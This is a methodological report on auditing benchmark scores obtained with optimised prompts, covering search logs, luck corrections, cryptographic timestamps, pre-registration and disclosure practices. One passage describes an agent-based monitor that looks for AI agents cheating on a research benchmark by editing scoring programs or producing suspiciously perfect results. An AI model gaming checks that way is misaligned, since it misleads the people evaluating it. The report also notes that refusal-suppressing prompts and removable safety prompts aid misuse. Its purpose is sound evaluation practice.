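A developer may object that testing a model without its safety prompt is unfair, because the product people use includes that prompt. If a children's homework service always runs GPT-4o-mini with the child-safety instructions from *MinorBench*, the relevant refusal rate is 97.0%, not the 4.3% measured without those instructions.

This is right as long as the tested prompt is present and unchanged wherever people can use the model, but often it isn't. Business customers who connect their own software to a model may write their own system prompt, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the prompt out. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in the developer's app and 60% without the app's prompt. If nine in ten users use the app, the average refusal rate is 91.5%, but the relevant rate for people who want harmful help is 60%,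 because they can choose to use the model without the prompt.

The context in which the prompt is tested also has to match the context in which it is deployed. A prompt that works at the start of a conversation may have less influence after fifty messages or a long document, and Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their results extend to such conversations and agents. A developer who tuned the prompt on the test items can't rely on the score even for a product that uses that prompt, because real users will send other requests.

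Dangerous-capability tests still need strong elicitation. A safety prompt may stop a model from using a skill, but anyone who can remove the prompt can still use the skill. Microsoft rates a model's risk separately before and after safeguards. Refusal tests would also benefit from separate scores for the model with and without its deployed prompt.

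## Logging optimised prompts with timestamps

An auditor needs a search log, which is a dated record of every candidate prompt, its scores and the conditions of each run. Readers can't tell from a published score how many prompts were tried, which questions were used to choose between them or whether a rival model's prompt was optimised in the same way, and they can rarely tell from the final prompt either.

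### What to record

Each field earns its place by helping an auditor answer a question about the score.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Full text of every candidate, including rejected ones | How many prompts competed, and do any contain benchmark questions? |
| Parent prompt, and everything the writer of the new prompt had read | Where did the wording come from, and could held-out items have influenced it? |
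| Item identifiers and the text of each item | Do the selection set and the held-out set overlap? |
| Score and raw reply for each item | How much could luck have added, and did the answers improve or only their format? |
| Exact model version, with temperature, token limit, option order and scoring rule | Did all the scores come from the same model under the same conditions? |
| Optimiser version, settings and random seed | Could somebody else repeat the search? |
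| Tokens and money, both allowed and spent, for each model | Did every model get a comparable search? |
| Times of proposal, scoring, freezing (fixing the final prompt) and the first held-out run | Did the developer choose the prompt before testing it? |
| Errors, restarts and abandoned runs | Did the developer drop a run because of a fault or because of its score? |

Optimisers reject prompts at different stages, so the log has to give the stage at which each candidate dropped out. Only candidates scored on the selection set count when estimating the gain from luck. When Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on MATH-500 with DeepSeek, the reflection model wrote five new prompts. Two failed on a small batch of training questions and never reached the selection set, so the count is three. SkillOpt accepted three of 20 edits on the same benchmark, but all 20 count because it scored every one on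 the selection set.

Item identifiers are not enough to rule out overlap. Hu and Tang separated their held-out items by identifier, then found that 12 question texts in the TREC held-out set also appeared under other identifiers in the remaining pool. In 58 of their 144 main TREC runs, the selection or feedback questions included at least one of these duplicates. Removing the 12 questions hardly changed the results, but Hu and Tang could check this only because they had the text of the items.

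Parupudi released a table with one correct-or-incorrect mark for every model, question and harness setting, and anyone can recompute all his figures from it in about ten seconds. An auditor can't tell from the marks alone whether a model was wrong or the program failed to read its answer, so the log should keep the replies too. It should also record the order of the options. Parupudi built his TruthfulQA items by adding three wrong answers after the correct one, so in his reference setting the correct answer comes first in all 679. A prompt that made a model favour the first option would do very well there, and an auditor would need the option order to see why.

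Reusing the random seed repeats the optimiser's own random choices, such as which questions it draws, but doesn't guarantee the same replies from the model. Hu and Tang ran one starting prompt several times on GSM8K with the model set to always choose the most likely word. Up to 9.8% of the marks differed between two runs, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%, because a busy server groups requests differently each time. An auditor who repeats a search may therefore select a different prompt even if the log is accurate.

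A log should record both the budget allowed and the budget used, because optimisers can exceed their limit. Giummarra and colleagues allowed GEPA 400 scored answers on MATH-500, and it used 445 because it checks the limit only between rounds. A log should also leave unknown costs blank, unlike their Qwen logs, which contain cost fields set to zero although the search wasn't free.

Abandoned runs are the easiest entries to leave out of a log. Hu and Tang restarted all their GEPA runs twice after technical faults. In one case, a limit on open files had made model calls fail, and DSPy had scored the failures as wrong answers. They report that they fixed both faults before analysing any results, and they kept the old outputs. A developer could give the same explanation for dropping a disappointing search, so the log should record when the developer found the fault and when they restarted the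 search.

### An invented audit

Suppose a developer announces that prompt optimisation has raised the benchmark score of its model A from 72% to 77%, ahead of model B's 75%. An auditor asks for the log and finds these entries.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:10 | Model A, seed prompt, 150 selection questions: 108 correct (72.0%) |
| 2 to 4 March | Model A, candidates 1 to 11, same questions: candidate 7 is best with 114 correct (76.0%) |
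| 5 March, 10:00 | Model A, 300 held-out questions: 216 correct with the seed (72.0%), 218 with candidate 7 (72.7%) |
| 5 March, 14:20 | Candidate 12 proposed, with candidate 7 as its parent |
| 5 March, 15:05 | Model A, candidate 12, selection questions: 116 correct (77.3%) |
| 5 March, 15:40 | Model A, candidate 12, held-out questions: 223 correct (74.3%) |
| 6 March, 11:00 | Model B, default prompt, selection questions: 113 correct (75.3%) |

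The announced 77% is candidate 12's score on the selection questions, which were also used to choose it as the winner. From the marks for each question, the auditor calculates that the difference between a candidate and the seed has a standard deviation of 0.30 per question, so the standard error of a measured gain is $0.30/\sqrt{150}$, or 2.4 points. The chance-gain factor for the best of 12 candidates is 1.63, so luck alone would give a gain of about 4 points. If none of the 12 prompts were better than the seed, the best would still gain 5.3 points or more about one time in six. The auditor concludes that the selection score is weak evidence that the prompt helps, and no basis for saying that it adds 5 points.

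On the held-out questions, candidate 12 gained 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7. This would be the better figure to publish, except that candidate 12 was written four hours after the developer first ran the held-out set. The timing alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong. If an optimiser wrote candidate 12 without access to the held-out results, the developer only chose between two finished prompts, and luck in that choice would add at most about a point. But if an engineer read the questions that candidate 7 got wrong and wrote candidate 12 to fix them, those 300 questions are no longer held out, and the size of the error can't be calculated. To find out which happened, the auditor checks the log field that records what the prompt's writer had read. If it's blank, the auditor should ask for a test on new questions.

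Model B has one entry, a run with the default prompt. With default prompts for both, B leads A by five questions out of 150, a gap that chance could easily explain. A's announced lead appears only after 12 attempts to improve its prompt and none to improve B's. The auditor concludes that the log doesn't support any ranking of the two models. To get one, the developer would have to give B a comparable search and score both models on questions that neither search had used.

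If the developer had released only candidate 12's text, the auditor could have checked it for copied questions or supplied facts, but wouldn't have known about the other 11 candidates, the order of events on 5 March or that no search was run for B. Running A's prompt on fresh questions would give better evidence of A's own score than any log. But fresh questions are expensive, the model may no longer be available, and rerunning A's prompt would not show how much work went into B's.

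### Correcting the winner's score

A log with a mark for every question also allows a rough correction for luck. It uses the rejected candidates, because the spread of their scores helps to separate real differences from noise. In the invented log, the 12 candidates average 111 correct answers (74.0%), and their scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Any two candidates got different marks on about 9% of the questions. The difference between two prompts contains the noise of both, so half of its variance belongs to each. The noise specific to one candidate therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.045/150}$, or 1.7 points.
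2. The variance of the 12 scores is $2.0^2 = 4$, and noise accounts for $1.7^2$, about 3. The remaining quarter reflects real differences between the prompts.
3. Candidate 12 leads the average candidate by 3.3 points. A quarter of that lead, 0.8 points, is probably real.
4. The average candidate beat the seed by 2.0 points, so the corrected gain is 2.8 points.

That is about half the announced gain and close to the held-out result. The estimate is rough because there are only 12 candidates, and the real share could plausibly be anything from zero to a half. The correction also does not change the 2.0 points in step 4. If the seed did badly on these 150 questions by chance, all 12 candidates would look better by the same amount, and comparing them with each other could not reveal the error.

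This shared error grows when a search uses the same questions for many rounds. Hu and Tang tried the correction on 151 runs with 16 selection items. It cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error fell only from 15.5 points to 10.7. The correction took too much off the large real gains on TREC and too little off the false gains on Banking77 and GSM8K, and these mistakes cancelled out in the average. Scoring the seed and the current prompt on 64 unused items brought the typical error down to 5.7 points. With 256 selection items, the correction raised the typical error slightly, from 4.7 points to 5.3.

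Item-level logs can therefore help to correct a single choice between candidates, but an auditor still needs held-out scores to measure the inflation that builds up over many rounds on the same questions.

### What the times add

Without timestamps, the hypothetical log would have contained the same 12 prompts and scores, and the auditor would have had no reason to ask about candidate 12. Timestamps are most important for establishing whether a prompt was chosen before or after testing.

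Timestamps also help to match runs to changes in the model. Companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. If the company that hosts model A had done this on 4 March, the seed's selection score would come from the old version and candidate 12's from the new one, and the update could account for part of the gain. Rescoring the seed on the day of the final test would remove the problem. The harness changes too. UK AISI's (2026) release notes for Inspect, its evaluation software, list two versions dated the same day, so a date alone doesn't identify the version and the log needs the version number.

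A benchmark's release date can be even more useful. A prompt frozen in May can't have been tuned on questions written in June. If the questions existed in May but were unpublished, the auditor has to ask whether the developer had early access.

Timestamps can reveal problems unrelated to the order in which prompts were chosen and tested. In Giummarra and colleagues' main Qwen run on MATH-500, 12 requests timed out, nine of them with SkillOpt's advice in the prompt. The timestamps show that the researchers ran the four prompt conditions one after another. The advice may have slowed the model, or the server may have been slow for a few hours while that condition was running. If the researchers had mixed the conditions, a slow server would have affected all four.

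All this assumes that the timestamps are right. A developer can set back the clocks on its own computers or edit the dates in a file. Even honest records can disagree. In Hu and Tang's plan for their main study, the heading of an amendment gives the time as 16:15, eight minutes after the first run began at 16:07, but the file's last-modified time is 15:54, 13 minutes before the run. Hu and Tang report that the heading is wrong, and there is no reason to doubt them, but an outsider can't confirm this because both times come from their own files.

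A developer can also withhold the logs of entire searches. It could run ten searches of 12 candidates each, log every one completely and accurately, and hand over only the log of the search with the best result. Every timestamp in that log would be correct, but the auditor would count 12 candidates instead of 120.

### Hash chains, published digests and trusted timestamps

Cryptography can guard against altered entries and false dates, but not against searches missing from the log. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash or digest, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same digest, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. Giummarra and colleagues found that the prompt GEPA returned for Qwen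 on HotpotQA had the same digest as the seed, which confirmed that the search had changed nothing.

A hash chain links the entries of a log. If $r_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the digest for that entry is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\, r_i)$$

where $\Vert$ means that the program joins the previous digest and the new entry before hashing them. If somebody later changes candidate 5's score, $h_5$ changes, and so does every digest after it. But this is little protection while the developer has the only copy, since a program could rebuild the whole chain in a second.

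The developer therefore has to keep a copy of a digest where it can't alter it. It can send the latest digest to an auditor every evening, or post it on a public site that it can't edit. One digest covers all the earlier entries, and nobody can read the prompts from it. If the developer changes an old entry afterwards, the rebuilt chain will no longer match the digest that others have.

A trusted timestamp serves the same purpose but proves the date more formally. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The procedure relies on a time-stamping authority, an organisation that both sides trust to keep an accurate clock.

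1. The developer computes the digest of its log.
2. It sends the authority the digest and the name of the hash function, and can add a large random number. The log itself stays with the developer.
3. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the digest has the right length. It does not examine the digest in any other way.
4. The authority returns a token that contains the digest, the time, a unique serial number and the random number if there was one. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
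5. The developer verifies the signature and checks that the digest and the random number match what it sent.
6. Months later, an auditor computes the digest of the log again. If it equals the one in the token and the signature is valid, the log existed in exactly this form by the time in the token.

The token only gives a latest possible date. A log with a token from 5 March could have been written a minute or a month before the token was issued. To show that an entry is not older than its stated date, the developer can include in it something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the token for the previous day's log. The entry must then have been written between the times on the two tokens.

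The order of tokens issued close together may be unclear. By default, Adams and colleagues allow two tokens to be ordered only when the gap between their times is larger than their combined margins of error. If each is accurate to within one second, tokens 1.5 seconds apart could be in either order. An authority can promise a strict order, but the default is good enough for a prompt search, where the important steps are usually minutes or hours apart.

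The choice of hash function matters more. The protocol requires one for which nobody can find two files with the same digest, but its examples include MD5 and SHA-1, and researchers have since found such pairs for both. Using SHA-256 prevents a dishonest developer from preparing two files with the same digest, getting a token and deciding later which file to show.

In the invented audit, suppose the developer had obtained a token at 09:55 on 5 March, just before the first held-out run in the log at 10:00. The auditor would then know that candidates 1 to 11 existed by 09:55 and that nobody had altered their recorded scores since. The token would not prove that the scores were true when the developer recorded them, or that the 10:00 run was really the first. The developer could have tested all 11 candidates on the held-out questions the night before and left those tests out of the log.

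Timestamps can't show that a record is complete, either. A developer who runs ten prompt searches can get a timestamp token for each and reveal only one. The protocol forbids the authority to name the requester in a token, and the serial numbers cover all of the authority's customers, so an auditor couldn't use names or serial numbers to discover the other nine.

### Pre-registration and outside custody

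Pre-registration means fixing a plan before the work starts and depositing a dated copy where the researcher can't change it. Custody means an outside evaluator keeps the held-out questions, the log or both. The table compares these safeguards with timestamping the log.

| Safeguard | Changed entries | False dates | Early use of held-out questions | Missing searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own log | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
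| Published digests or trusted timestamps | Detects changes to anything already stamped | Prevents dates earlier than the stamp | No protection | No protection |
| Plan in a public register | Protects the plan, not the results | Dates the plan | No protection | Exposes registered searches without a published result |
| Outside evaluator holds the held-out questions and the log | Prevents them | Prevents them | Prevents it | Private searches remain possible, but without the held-out questions |

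A developer can pre-register the procedure for a comparison, but not the optimised prompts, which don't exist until the optimiser has run. The plan can specify which models the developer will compare, the seed prompt and search budget for each, the optimiser and its version, the selection questions, the rule for choosing the winner, when to stop, and how often it may run the held-out set. In the invented example, such a plan would have recorded whether the search would end before 5 March and whether B would get its own search.

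Hu and Tang's study shows how far this works in practice. They report where they departed from their plan. They used a simpler statistical test than planned for two hypotheses, which changed one $p$-value from 0.054 to 0.062, and they repeated one run from scratch after a computer ran out of memory. For the GEPA experiments, they had planned to score every candidate on the held-out set, but cut this to a sample to save time. None of these changes looks suspicious, and readers of an unregistered study would probably not have heard about most of them. The weak point, as described earlier, is that the only evidence for the plan's date is the researchers' own file times. A copy in a public register or a trusted timestamp would have fixed that with almost no effort.

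A plan would also have helped with the choice between two complete runs. Giummarra and colleagues ran the whole Qwen experiment twice. They made the second run their main result because it had finished without interruptions, while the first had lost many requests to server faults. On MATH-500, GEPA's gain was 4.8 points in the first run and 7.6 in the second. They state that they made this choice after both sets of results existed, and they publish both. A rule written in advance, such as discarding any run with more than 5% failed requests, would have removed the doubt about whether the results influenced the choice. If they had not reported the first run, a timestamp on the second would not have shown that the first existed.

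Public registration helps reveal unreported searches only if people expect every search to be registered. If a developer registered ten plans and published one result, readers could ask what happened to the other nine, but they wouldn't know about searches that were never registered. A plan can also be too vague to constrain anyone. For example, "We will optimise the prompt and report the best result" would have allowed everything the hypothetical developer did.

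Giving an outside evaluator custody of the 300 questions deals with the problem more directly. If the evaluator accepts one frozen prompt for each model, the developer can run as many private searches as it likes, but it can't fit a prompt to questions it has never seen. A hundred private searches might still produce a better prompt, and the higher held-out score would then reflect a real improvement. The comparison with B could still be unfair, because the evaluator wouldn't know how much private work had gone into A's prompt.

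Custody is harder to arrange than the other safeguards. The evaluator needs access to the model, staff to run it and a supply of questions that haven't leaked, and the developer has to hand over prompts it may prefer to keep secret. Auditors also have to trust the evaluator, who could favour a client. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep only the held-out questions while the developer runs its own search and timestamps its log. The evaluator would then know how many prompts arrived and when, which are the two facts a developer has most reason to misreport. If only one safeguard is feasible, outside control of the held-out questions is probably the best choice, because it protects the score even when the log is incomplete.

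### What existing tools record

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, already records most of the fields needed for a single run in the log it writes for every evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log holds the task, the model, the creation time, the settings, the number of tokens and, for every question, the input, reply, correct answer and score. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* also lists the dataset, the scoring method and the git revision, which identifies the exact version of the evaluator's code. The log also includes the type and timing of individual events, and UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes how to extract them as tables.

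Inspect was not designed to record prompt searches, and none of the standard fields that AISI lists links a prompt to its parent. A search with 12 candidates would produce at least 12 logs, and an auditor would have to work out how they were related. Developers could add the parent's identifier, the name of the search and the time of freezing to each log as custom labels and data, but Inspect doesn't record these automatically.

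By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, though the user can choose to keep them all. It also keeps the identifiers that several model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give to each request, except when the user sends requests in batches. The provider may have its own record of when each request arrived, so if a product's developer uses another company's model, an auditor could in principle use the identifiers to ask that company to confirm the dates. This doesn't help when the developer and the provider are the same company.

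People can change an Inspect log after the run, often for good reasons. If a fault in the marking program produced a wrong score, a user can correct the score, and the log keeps the old value with the editor's name and reason. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists commands that exclude questions from the results of a finished run or score them as empty attempts. But the editor types in the name and reason, and anyone with access to the file can write a new version of it. The edit history helps people disclose their changes, but an outside party can detect undisclosed ones only if it has a digest of the log from the moment the run ended.

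Auditors may also want help reading the logs, since a long agent run can produce gigabytes of them. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used an AI agent built on Inspect to look for cheating after each run of *ResearchGym*, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out research tasks. The agent reads the logs, saved versions and file changes, and flags things like edits to the scoring program or suspiciously perfect results. They tested it by planting known kinds of cheating and adjusted its instructions until it caught them, which gives little indication of how often it would miss kinds they hadn't thought of. A similar agent could search a prompt log for copied questions or for candidate prompts dated after the held-out run, though a short program could check the dates more reliably.

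The optimisers keep some of the history that Inspect lacks. GEPA's run files list each accepted candidate, its parent and its scores. Hu and Tang needed such files when they lost the saved state of 15 GEPA runs after giving back their rented servers. They used the logs alone to rebuild the pool of candidates, the validation scores and the prompt that GEPA would have returned after 1,000 scored answers. They did the same for 30 runs whose saved state had survived, and every reconstruction matched it.

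The archive that Giummarra and colleagues released with their study comes closer to a full search log than most. It includes the final prompts, a record for each question, configuration files, some run logs and a list of SHA-256 digests. For the main Qwen runs, they froze the prompts before the final evaluation. The researchers deliberately left out the optimisers' conversations, so outsiders can't see what the reflection model was given when it generated each prompt. The DeepSeek part of the archive lacks the original optimiser logs, so readers can't use them to check the published diagram of how the winning MATH-500 prompt evolved. For Qwen, the researchers recorded digests of the model files on their computer, but not which public version those files came from.

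## What evaluators disclose, and the obstacles to fuller logs

Few evaluators publish anything close to a search log, and most leave out even basic settings of the final run. The best evidence comes from *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers first posted in May 2026. *Frontier Lag* searched a database of scholarly work for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, screened each title and abstract and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal questions. It then checked the full text of 4,766 papers for the settings they reported.

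| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every configuration setting that applies to the model | 1.2% |

Two people coded a sample to check the choice of papers and the more subjective judgements. Some papers may report their settings in a supplement or code repository, so the true disclosure rates could be somewhat higher.

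The first row makes disclosure look better than it is, because a paper can report its strategy (for instance, that the model got no worked examples) without printing the prompt. In an earlier audit cited by *Frontier Lag*, Ko and colleagues looked for the exact prompt in 159 papers from leading medical journals and found it in 49.1%. The settings counted in the last row don't include the number of prompts tried, so a team that tried fifty prompts and reported the best could still be among the 1.2%.

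*Frontier Lag* introduces the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reader today would take it to be about. The paper may have tested an old model, a cheaper version of the best one, or a good model with weak or unreported settings. About half of the abstracts (52.5%) state their conclusions about AI in general, so a reader may be told that AI fails at some task without learning that the researchers tested only GPT-4o mini with no tools.

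The audit measures the first two parts of the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers give no test date, so the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among 746 papers that gave a date, it was 3.52 points, though those papers may differ in other ways. The missing test dates therefore leave the size of the gap uncertain by a factor of about four.

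The audit illustrates the effect of weak settings by starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applying nine downgrades, such as an older model, no reasoning and no tools, to reach 9.9%. This is weak evidence about settings because only three of the nine steps come from measurements on that benchmark, and each of those three also changes the model. The audit reran no evaluations, so it doesn't show how many published conclusions would change with better elicitation.

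### Systems that improve themselves

Some AI systems repeatedly revise their own prompts, tools or weights and keep the changes that score well. This process is much like prompt optimisation, and developers can likewise mistake a lucky score for a real improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, coded the full text of 114 studies of self-improvement, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving.

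Of those 90 studies, 90% report some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development, but this includes cases where the separation was partial or unstated. Only 60% report a score on tasks that played no part in selecting changes, and 22% evaluate two or more reruns of the whole process. In a random sample coded by a person, these last two figures were lower, at 45% and 14%. For a large share of these studies, readers therefore cannot tell how much of the gain came from choosing a version that scored well by chance, and for most they cannot tell whether a second run would have worked.

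Twenty-six studies claim that the procedure for making improvements has itself become better. Suppose version 1 of an optimiser raises a prompt's score from 60% to 68%, and version 2 then raises it to 74%. These gains don't show which version is better, because version 2 started from a better prompt and its smaller gain may have been harder to achieve. To compare them, a researcher has to run both versions from the same prompt with the same budget. Chen and colleagues found a related comparison in 23 of the 26 studies, but only four with the same starting point and a matched budget.

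Reporting is also patchy in studies that use language models as judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 227 papers that compare systems this way. Of the papers to which each question applied, about 20% reported replication and 46% reported the uncertainty of their results. Here too, a language model coded the papers, and its codes matched hand checks about 88% of the time.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) recommends a control in which nothing changes, to show how large a "gain" noise alone can produce. The paper is about models that train on their own output, but the advice is easy to apply to a prompt search. The evaluator would run the seed prompt again as if it were a new candidate. This takes little compute, and including the run in the search log would give an auditor a direct measure of the noise.

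Poor documentation in AI research predates language models. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which Gundersen and Kjensmo examined 400 papers from two AI conferences and found that none documented every variable needed to reproduce its results.

### Launch announcements

Companies usually publish a table comparing a new model's scores with its rivals'. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables from four launches in early September. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Marie objects that companies often publish such figures with very little detail about the exact harness, prompts, tools and sampling, so the four scores can't be used to rank the models.

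Google and Meta publish notes on their methods that include the sources of rivals' scores. Both took their DeepSWE figures for other models from a public leaderboard, and Google copied one score for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table repeats whole blocks of Anthropic's numbers, so Marie infers that OpenAI copied them. Companies' figures for the same model and benchmark sometimes differed by very large amounts.

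| Benchmark and model | In Anthropic's table | In Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 leads Sol in both AutomationBench columns, but a reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would conclude that Sol was almost 20 points better. Marie suggests that the benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring must have differed.

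Marie points out that copying a rival's published score can be fairer than running its model badly. But when a company copies a score, its own search log isn't enough to check the comparison. An auditor checking Google's table would also need Anthropic's log, which Anthropic has no duty to share with Google's readers.

Some scores have no outside comparison. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and no details of the benchmark's contents or how they were checked.

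### An audit trail for the benchmark

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what the publisher did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

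His main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and stopped recommending in February 2026. Some of its tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that appeared in the reference solution but not in the task. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then found in July that about 30% of its public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published this finding without identifying the broken tasks.

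Ganhotra's trail covers the test, whereas a search log covers how somebody prepared the model for it.

| Problem | Ganhotra's trail | Search log |
|---|---|---|
| A test requires a function name that the task never gives | Reports it | Doesn't show it directly |
| The tasks may have been in the model's training data | Reports the checks for leaks | Doesn't show it |
| The developer tried 100 prompts and published the best | Doesn't show it | Shows it |
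| A rival model had only the default prompt | Doesn't show it | Shows it |

Some errors show up only when an auditor has both the prompt log and the audit trail. Suppose an optimiser reads the error messages from failed tests and adds "call the helper function `parse_date`" to the prompt. In the log, this looks like ordinary coding advice. The audit trail would show that the tests require that name even though the question doesn't mention it, so the auditor would know that the prompt had supplied a missing part of the question.

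The two records would also help correct scores. Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 tasks, and the trail lists 300 faulty ones. If the log shows that the model passed 250 of the faulty tasks, its score on the others is 450 out of 700, or 64%. If it passed only 150, its score on the others is 550 out of 700, or 79%. This calculation requires a mark for each task and a list of the faulty ones, which is why OpenAI's missing labels matter.

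### What standards and rules ask for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST described the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and invited comments until the end of March.

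The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) built on that draft in its own guidance, which covers much of what belongs in a search log. It asks evaluators to document every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and to record the settings they discarded. They should also keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, record the model version, provider and exact code version, and label each run as debugging, development or final test.

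This covers the search as well as the final prompt. However, NAAIMES wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, so it isn't aimed at the figures developers publish about their own models, and it leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents. It recommends keeping records without requiring anyone to publish them, and it doesn't call for digests or other proof that the records are unaltered. It also doesn't specify which steps an evaluator with little money should take first.

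The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but signatories use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to NAAIMES, the code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducing a score requires the final prompt and the settings, but not the rejected candidates. Internal validity means that the result isn't an artefact of the method, which is hard to demonstrate for an optimised prompt without some account of the search. A regulator might not interpret the requirement as calling for such an account.

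For academic papers, *Frontier Lag* proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that includes the model version, the evaluation date, the reasoning mode and the tools. It would bind researchers only if journals or funders adopted it, as the audit recommends. The audit also describes guidelines by Baltes and colleagues for software engineering research, which include a request for input prompts and logs. A list of final settings would have prevented much of the confusion over the September launches, but readers still wouldn't have known how many prompts each company had tried.

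### Obstacles to publication

Developers have several reasons to withhold a full log, and some are better than others.

The most serious obstacle is that some prompts are dangerous to publish. A prompt that stops a model from refusing harmful requests would help anyone who wanted to misuse it, and the log of a dangerous-capability test also contains the model's successful answers, which could be more dangerous than the prompt. Determined attackers can run their own optimisers, but publishing the prompts would save them the work. However, most of what an auditor needs to judge whether a search was fair is harmless. The developer can publish the number of candidates, the budget, the dates and a table of scores that identifies questions only by number, and show the text to a few people under secure conditions. The great majority of benchmarks, such as those for grade-school arithmetic, don't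 raise this problem because their prompts are safe to publish.

Logs can also leak test items. A full log contains every question used, often with its answer, and a later model may train on it. Even the final prompt can leak items if it includes worked examples or if the optimiser copied questions into it, as happened with the research agent described earlier. The developer can replace each question with a digest of its text, which lets an auditor check for overlap between the selection set and the held-out set without seeing the questions. Digests match only when the texts are identical, so the developer should first remove differences in spacing and punctuation, though reworded duplicates would still go undetected. Once a benchmark is no longer used, the full text can be published with much less harm.

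Companies may regard their prompts as trade secrets, especially if the tested prompt is part of a product. But the chess study found that a prompt tuned for one model often lowered other models' scores, so a rival may gain less from copying it than the company fears. Secrecy also makes the company's own results harder to confirm. NAAIMES advises outside evaluators to investigate large differences between their results and the developer's, which can reveal a faulty connection to the model. If the developer used a secret prompt, an evaluator who gets a lower score can't tell whether the connection or the prompt is responsible. A company that wants to keep its product prompt private could publish a second score with a prompt it is willing to show.

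The size of the logs is a fairly small obstacle. With 100 candidates, 300 questions and 2,000 tokens per question, a search produces 60 million tokens, or roughly 240 megabytes of text. For agents, if each of 100 candidates attempted 50 tasks at the 50-million-token limit that AISI used, the total would be 250 billion tokens, or about a terabyte. At the average cost AISI reported, about $10 a run, generating that log would cost around $50,000, while storing it for a year would cost a few hundred dollars at most. Reading the log would take more work than storing it, but an auditor could estimate the gain from luck using only the table of marks, which would have 5,000 entries, and read a random sample of the rest.

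Finally, companies withdraw old models, and nobody can then repeat the search. Academic publishing can't easily keep up. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common main model in the papers from early 2026 that *Frontier Lag* examined. A log matters more once the model is gone, because it is the only evidence left. An auditor can still mark the saved answers again, count the candidates and check the order of events, but can't confirm that the answers came from that model. It therefore helps to rerun a few entries while the model is still available. Open models avoid the problem as long as somebody keeps the exact files.

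### Who should see the log

A developer can publish the whole log, show it only to auditors, or publish digests and keep the text private.

| | Full publication | Auditors only | Digests with private text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check the score | Anyone | The chosen auditors | Nobody, until the developer shows the text |
| Dangerous prompts and test items | Exposed | Safe if the auditors keep them secure | Safe |
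| Later changes to the log | Visible to anyone with an old copy | Visible if the auditors kept a copy | Visible once the developer shows the text |
| Main weakness | The test items may be spoiled | Everyone else has to trust the auditors | The developer can refuse to show the text |

Readers can't learn from digests alone how many prompts were tested or whether a separate prompt search was run for a rival model. Someone could also recover a short prompt from its digest by guessing the wording, hashing each guess and looking for a match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random string to the prompt before hashing it, and reveal the string only to the auditor.

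How well auditor access works depends heavily on who the auditors are. If the developer chooses and pays them, they have a reason to be lenient, and the public sees only their verdict. Outside checks also seem rare so far, judging by the low marks Stelling and colleagues gave companies' safety frameworks on this point.

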